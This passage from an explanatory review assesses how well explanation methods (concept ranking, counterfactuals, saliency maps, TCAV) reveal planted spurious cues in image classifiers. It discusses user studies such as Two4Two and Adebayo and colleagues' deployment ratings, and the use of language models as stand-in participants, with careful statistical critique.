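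They measured each feature's true effect on 200 new pictures in which the two features were independent. Like Goyal and colleagues with the coloured bars, they compared the average output with and without the feature.

Across all 800 comparisons, VCR's scores correlated at 0.53 with the true effects, accounting for about 28% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but there was no significant positive correlation for the two pairs about position (left or right, and top or bottom). Janizek and colleagues point out that saliency maps are better suited to questions of position.

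These figures may be somewhat too high. For two of the six successful pairs, the expected words didn't work, so the researchers replaced them after seeing which words scored highest. "Empty" and "filled" became "loops" and "spots", while "striped" and "solid" became "bars" and "cube". The new words make sense for the pictures, but choosing them from 10,000 candidates after seeing the results can inflate the correlation. The comparison also covers only the words for the planted features, so it gives no false-positive rate for the thousands of other words.

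A simpler method, which correlates the word ratings with the model's outputs without using the model's internals, did slightly better on this test. Such a method can succeed whenever the test pictures have the same correlations as the training pictures, so the first experiment couldn't show that VCR's results reflect the model rather than the data.

Janizek and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the correlations changed between training and testing. In the training pictures, one feature appeared in every positive and no negative. The second appeared in 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, so a model that used it should have treated it as evidence for "negative". In the test pictures, the second feature appeared in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. Across 60 models, VCR gave this feature the expected negative sign 92% of the time, compared with 18%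 for the simpler method.

This is the strongest evidence for VCR, because the two methods make opposite predictions. But to calculate these percentages, the researchers inferred the correct sign from the design of the training data. The first feature predicted the label perfectly, so some models may have ignored the second one, in which case neither sign would be right. The experiment also left out the two position pairs, on which VCR had already failed.

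They then applied VCR to photographs of skin lesions. Adding worked examples to the prompt of a related model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, improved its diagnoses for people with darker skin and made them worse for people with lighter skin. The concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin). The photographs that best matched these concepts mostly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. The ink concepts were significant for darker skin with or without the worked examples, but for lighter skin only when the prompt had no examples.

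To test the resulting prediction, they generated pictures of healthy skin, added four purple dots to each and measured the change in the log-probability of "malignant". As predicted, the dots had an effect for darker skin in both settings, but for lighter skin only without the examples. In OpenFlamingo-4B, concepts such as "neck" and "hair" lowered the probability. Pictures of faces and scalps also lowered it compared with plain skin.

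The edits support the hypotheses more convincingly than the ranking alone does. A control, such as green dots of the same size, would have made this evidence stronger by showing whether the model responds to surgical ink or to any conspicuous mark. The pictures also contained no lesions, so it is unclear how much the ink would change the diagnosis of a real one. In chest X-rays, a leading concept was "wiring", which matched images with pacemaker wires and electrodes. Janizek and colleagues regard VCR as a way to generate hypotheses for people to check, and the misleading names of some concepts are a good reason to use it that way.

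### What to report about a general preference

Suppose an experimenter adds stripes to 1,000 photographs and the log-odds of "zebra" rise by 0.5 on average. This average shows the direction and size of the effect, but not how consistent it is across photographs. If the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the log-odds rise in only 60% of the photographs, so "stripes favour zebra" poorly predicts the effect on any single one. The experimenter should therefore also report the share of images that change in the average direction or, for edits of varying strength, an $R^2$ like the one for the rendered animals.

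A control concept shows how much of the effect is specific to stripes. If dots with the same contrast and area raise the log-odds by 0.4, most of the 0.5 increase from stripes would probably occur with any bold pattern. A claim that one feature matters more than another requires edits of comparable strength, and the comparison is worth repeating at several strengths to see whether the order holds.

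A claim about a whole type of network requires testing several networks of that type. The four that Geirhos and colleagues tested all favoured texture, but their shape bias ranged from 17% to 43%, so testing only one would have given a misleading idea of how strong the preference is.

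## Whether people find the planted bias with an explanation

An explanation can do well on every computed measure and still not help the reader. A map may highlight the right region so faintly that nobody notices, or people may notice it and draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers can test this by training a network with a known bias, showing people explanations of the network, and asking them what it relies on.

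People can also discover biases without an explanation method. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Twitter's users, who discovered that its automatic image cropping favoured white people over people of colour. An explanation method is therefore worth using only if it helps people find more than they would by comparing images with the model's outputs.

### Three displays of one network

Sixt and colleagues tested whether people could find a planted bias with an explanation, using Two4Two, their images of rendered animals called Peeky and Stretchy. The network that classified the animals relied on leg position, colour and block shape, and hardly at all on background or posture. They recruited 240 people online and randomly assigned 80 to each of three displays. Every display was a grid of 50 images, in ten rows and five columns, so that each group had the same number to learn from.

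One group saw ordinary images sorted into columns by the network's output, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. This display used only the outputs, so it served as the baseline.

Another group saw counterfactual explanations. The network was invertible, which means that its features can be turned back into an image. With $\varphi$ for the layers that compute the features and $w$ for the weights of the final linear classifier, a counterfactual explanation for image $x$ is

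$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big).$$

This step changes the logit by exactly $\alpha\, w^\top w$, so the researchers could choose $\alpha$ to get any output they wanted. Each row showed one animal gradually changing as the output moved from Peeky to Stretchy.

The remaining group saw concepts that an algorithm had found in a middle layer by splitting its activations into ten components. The researchers kept the five components that correlated most with the logit, though even these correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.34. For each concept, participants saw two rows of example images with the relevant regions highlighted and had to work out what the examples had in common.

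All participants watched three tutorial videos and answered comprehension questions. They then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system and wrote a reason for each answer. They earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. Sixt and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses and main tests. They expected participants to do better with counterfactuals than with the sorted images, and worse with concepts.

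Two annotators then read the written answers and excluded 48 people who had pasted the same text everywhere or seriously misunderstood the task, leaving 192.

### What the participants got right

The table gives the share of correct answers. The last two rows are calculated from the rows above them and do not appear in the study.

| Attribute | Sorted images (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
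|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Average of the relevant three (arithmetic) | 79% | 91% | 37% |
| Average of the irrelevant two (arithmetic) | 83% | 75% | 25% |

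Counterfactuals did not significantly improve overall accuracy (P = 0.441), while concepts were significantly worse than the sorted images (P < 0.001).

Counterfactuals and sorted images may still differ in how well they work, even though the result was not significant. If each person's five answers were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so counterfactuals could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 9 points better. Small differences also call for caution because scores for the sorted images varied between studies. In an earlier study, the same researchers showed the sorted images to 50 people and kept the data from 43, to check that the display left room for improvement. Those 43 people averaged 73.4%, about 7 points below the group that saw the same kind of display in the main study. That gap is about twice the difference between counterfactuals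 and sorted images.

Excluding participants may also have favoured the explanation methods. The annotators removed 9 people from the sorted-image group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If a confusing explanation makes people more likely to misunderstand the task, removing them makes that explanation look better than it would in ordinary use.

The concept group's accuracy was 32%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Calling every attribute relevant would have given 60%, and calling every attribute irrelevant 40%. The written answers show that many people found the display hard because they expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal and couldn't separate its colour from its shape. This kind of confusion should lower accuracy only to about 50%, however, and it doesn't explain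 why 81% of the group called the background relevant. A replication would be useful before anyone concludes that such concepts mislead people this badly.

### Hits and false alarms

Overall accuracy combines two abilities, recognising the attributes the network uses and dismissing those it ignores. Background and posture are negative controls for the second ability. With the sorted images, people called relevant attributes relevant 79% of the time and irrelevant ones relevant 17% of the time. With counterfactuals, both rates were higher, at 91% and 25%.

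Psychologists often combine the two rates into a single measure of how well people tell the cases apart:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who answers at random has a $d'$ of 0, however often they say "relevant". From the averages above, $d'$ is about 1.8 for the sorted images, 2.0 for counterfactuals and −1.0 for concepts. These values are rough because they pool different people and attributes, but they suggest that the extra hits from counterfactuals slightly outweighed the extra false alarms.

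Counterfactuals raised false alarms for only one of the two irrelevant attributes. The rate for the background rose from 4% to 21%, while the rate for posture was just under 30% with either display. If counterfactuals had simply made people readier to say "relevant", both rates would have risen. Sixt and colleagues report that the rise for the background was significant (P = 0.033), as were the improvements for leg position (P < 0.001) and colour (P = 0.033). They corrected these tests for multiple comparisons but had not registered them in advance, so the results for single attributes are weaker evidence than the overall comparison.

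The background false alarms came from faint changes in the generated images. To measure these, the researchers trained a separate network on unbiased images to estimate each attribute's value. Along a row of counterfactuals, leg position changed by 0.662 on average, block shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and background by 0.045. Of the 21 participants who wrote that they had noticed the background change, 12 concluded that it was relevant and 9 considered it too small to matter. Another 29 saw no change and answered correctly.

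The 12 participants may have been partly right. The counterfactuals follow the classifier's weights, so a faint change in the background could mean that the background slightly influences the output. The question allowed only "relevant" or "irrelevant", so participants could not say that the background mattered a little. Asking them to rate each attribute's importance would separate those who thought this from those who thought the background was a major factor.

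Colour was only a statistical tendency, but many participants in all groups expected every image to fit a rule. One saw blue animals of both kinds among the sorted images and ruled colour out. Participants who reasoned in terms of "more likely" dealt with such exceptions better. A row of counterfactuals makes the tendency easier to see because it shows one animal changing colour as the output changes, whereas the sorted images show different animals that vary in many ways at once.

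### Would you deploy this model?

Adebayo and colleagues ran a user study in addition to computing similarity scores. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not tell the other.

Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings.

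| Display | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The stars mark results the paper reports as statistically significant, presumably compared with the control. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the mean rating for each explanation differed from the control's. They also ran an analysis of variance across the four displays, followed by a Tukey–Kramer test, which compares every pair of displays while limiting the overall risk of a false positive. The paper doesn't give the p-values or the sizes of the differences.

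Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led participants to conclusively reject a spurious model if they hadn't been told about possible cues. Among those who had been told, only participants who saw TCAV scores conclusively rejected it, and the researchers limit this success to visible cues. Knowing about possible cues didn't help without an explanation, since the informed control group gave the spurious model a higher median rating than the normal one.

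For uninformed participants, the table is slightly more favourable to the explanations than the conclusion is. They gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with each of the three explanations, compared with 4 in the control condition, and all three results are starred. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they also rated the spurious model lower than the normal one, so these explanations may have made them somewhat more suspicious of the spurious model, though not enough to reject it. The training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, which looks more like general distrust than detection of the bias.

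Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. If 26 of 50 people answer 4 and the other 24 answer 1, the median is 4. If two people change their answer from 4 to 1, the median drops to 1. The share of participants who rejected each model, with a margin of error, would be much more informative.

TCAV may have succeeded with informed participants because it tests named concepts, so a person who knows which cue to look for can read that cue's score. Participants in the Two4Two study had to interpret unnamed groups of highlighted images. Naming the concepts may matter more than whether a method uses concepts at all, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

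### The choice of task

In Two4Two, participants named the features that a network uses. This tests an explanation fairly directly, provided the experimenter has measured which features the network does use. Asking people to rate whether a model is fit for deployment is more realistic, but their ratings also depend on what they are willing to accept. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 4 can therefore come from someone who missed the cue or someone who found it and considered it acceptable.

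A third option is to have participants predict the model's output for new images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. People studied five examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new ones. Predictions can be scored objectively, but the test needs to include huskies on snow or wolves on grass to show whether people know what the model uses. If every wolf is on snow and every husky on grass, a person who has never noticed the snow can get all seven right by recognising the animals.

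Comparing two models is easier than judging one. In *NoMatterXAI* (2024), online workers saw explanations of two text classifiers and picked the one they thought had less gender bias. They did significantly better than chance in every comparison. But they knew from the question which bias to look for, and an engineer with a single model has nothing to compare it with.

Several recent studies give participants tasks that don't require any knowledge of the model. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidates. Sixt and colleagues consider such matching tasks oversimplified because they test whether people understand the explanation, not whether they learn anything about the model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information and whether it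 made them trust the classification. These ratings measure a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

### The choice of baseline

Participants scored 84.5% with counterfactuals, compared with 50% for guessing. This was only 3.7 points higher than with the sorted images, so they could apparently have learned most of what they learned from counterfactuals from the model's outputs alone. Without the sorted-image baseline, researchers would have credited the explanations with the whole improvement over guessing.

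An output-only baseline also needs good design. Fifty images sorted by the network's certainty are much easier to learn from than 50 in random order, and at least 51 participants in the baseline group mentioned the certainty labels in their reasoning. The labels occasionally confused participants, for example when an animal with clearly recognisable legs appeared under "unsure". The control group in Adebayo and colleagues' study also saw only predictions, but a display designed to reveal patterns might have helped them more.

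Another control replaces the explanation with an uninformative one. People may study an image longer because it comes with a heatmap, which could improve their answers even if the map is uninformative. *Sparks of Explainability* therefore included one group with uninformative maps and another with none. The uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions. Comparing good maps only with uninformative ones would therefore exaggerate their benefit, so the group without maps is needed to test whether explanations help.

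### Lay participants and abstract animals

The Two4Two participants were mostly new to machine learning. The animals were new to everyone, so nobody could use outside knowledge to guess the answer. This makes the comparison between displays cleaner, but real users have such knowledge. A radiologist may know that a hospital tag has nothing to do with arthritis, or may overlook it after years of seeing tags on X-rays. An engineer who is used to statistics would probably not dismiss colour because of a few exceptions.

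The participants also had more help than most users. They had passed comprehension tests, and another 145 people had dropped out or failed the automatic checks before completing the study. They received a list of five attributes, so they didn't have to think of the bias themselves. In this respect, they were more like Adebayo and colleagues' informed group than the uninformed one.

The study covers one network, one pair of planted cues and one design for each display. With a more conspicuous colour bias, the sorted images could have been enough to find it, and with a subtler one, the counterfactuals could have had a larger advantage. The concept result applies to unnamed components from one layer, and other layers or better examples might have improved it. Sixt and colleagues say they don't know which interface is best for each method.

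### Planted biases in studies since 2025

Newer studies also use models with known biases, but they tend to address easier questions. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on balanced photographs and the other on photographs in which men were overrepresented among the younger people and women among the older ones. Their method generates images that strongly activate a class, captions them with a model, and then uses a language model to write a report on possible biases from the captions.

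Crowd workers rated the reports from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and a language model rated them too:

| Report | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Younger class, biased classifier | 4.20 | 4.29 |
| Younger class, balanced classifier | 3.89 | 4.80 |
| Older class, biased classifier | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Older class, balanced classifier | 3.88 | 4.19 |

The researchers had told the workers about the biases in the data, so although the workers rated the reports as good, their ratings don't show that the reports helped them discover a bias. To test that, researchers could give both reports to workers who know nothing about the training data and ask them which classifier has a gender bias.

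Carnemolla and colleagues see strong agreement between the people and the language model. Both rated the reports highly, but they ranked them differently. They agree on which report is better in three of the six possible pairs, as expected by chance. This shows that similar averages are weak evidence that a model can replace people when the aim is to compare explanations. It doesn't show that the model is a bad judge, because there are only four reports and the differences are small.

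Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, measured whether human feedback improves a model. Six people marked the concepts that seemed spurious in biased models. One type of model, PIP-Net, shows its concepts as image patches, while the other, Post-hoc CBM, lists them in words. The method then gives more weight to training images that break the usual pairing of marked concepts and class, alters some of the others, and retrains the model. For Post-hoc CBM, the researchers repeated the process with a language model in place of the six people.

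The table shows accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. MetaShift, like Waterbirds, is an image dataset with a known misleading correlation.

| Model and data | Original | People mark, concepts only removed | People mark, full repair | Language model marks, full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% | – |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% | – |
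| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% | 58.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

The full repair helped in every case, but only removing the marked concepts made Post-hoc CBM worse. The language model's choices worked about as well as people's, given how much the results varied. Across the six people's sessions, the standard deviation for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds was 16 points.

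The language model's success also suggests that this task requires little insight into the classifier. Anyone asked to find spurious concepts in a bird classifier can cross out "beach" and "forest" because those words don't describe birds. This works only if the bias has an obvious name on the list. The study has no unbiased model to show how often people remove legitimate concepts. The final accuracy also depends on the repair as well as the choices, so running the same repair on randomly marked concepts would show how much human judgement contributed.

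### Language models in place of participants

User studies are slow, and Sixt and colleagues estimate that repeating theirs would cost about £2,500, so researchers have begun to use language models as stand-in participants. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to compare concept-based explanations at a larger scale, but presents the results as an approximation that can motivate studies with people, not replace them.

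Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared 14 models that process images and text with the results of five published user studies. The studies covered tasks such as improving a classifier, learning from explanations and deciding when to rely on advice. For each study, the researchers ranked the explanation types by the models' responses and correlated this ranking with the one from human participants. The correlation averaged 0.65 overall and 0.57 for improving a classifier, the task closest to debugging, where two of the 14 models had a negative correlation. None of the five studies planted a bias in an image classifier.

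Three of the studies compared only three conditions each, so high correlations can easily occur by chance. Without ties, Spearman's rank correlation for three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A random order has a one in six chance of matching the human order exactly and a one in two chance of a correlation of at least 0.5. A perfect score for one model on one of these studies is therefore weak evidence, though the positive overall averages of all 14 models are less likely to be due to chance.

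Kenny and colleagues also explain when a stand-in should get the order right. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the average human results for two explanations, and $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ the amounts by which the language model's averages differ from them. The order is certain to be the same if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

A language model that overrates every explanation by 10 points still ranks them correctly, because the errors cancel. In Two4Two, the sorted images and the concepts were 48.6 points apart, so even an inaccurate model would probably rank the concepts lower. The sorted images and the counterfactuals were only 3.7 points apart, so a slightly larger error on one of them could reverse the order. A language model might also fail to detect the faint background changes that misled 12 people, or respond to changes that no person would see. Kenny and colleagues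 recommend using these models alongside user studies, for example to decide which explanations are worth testing on people.
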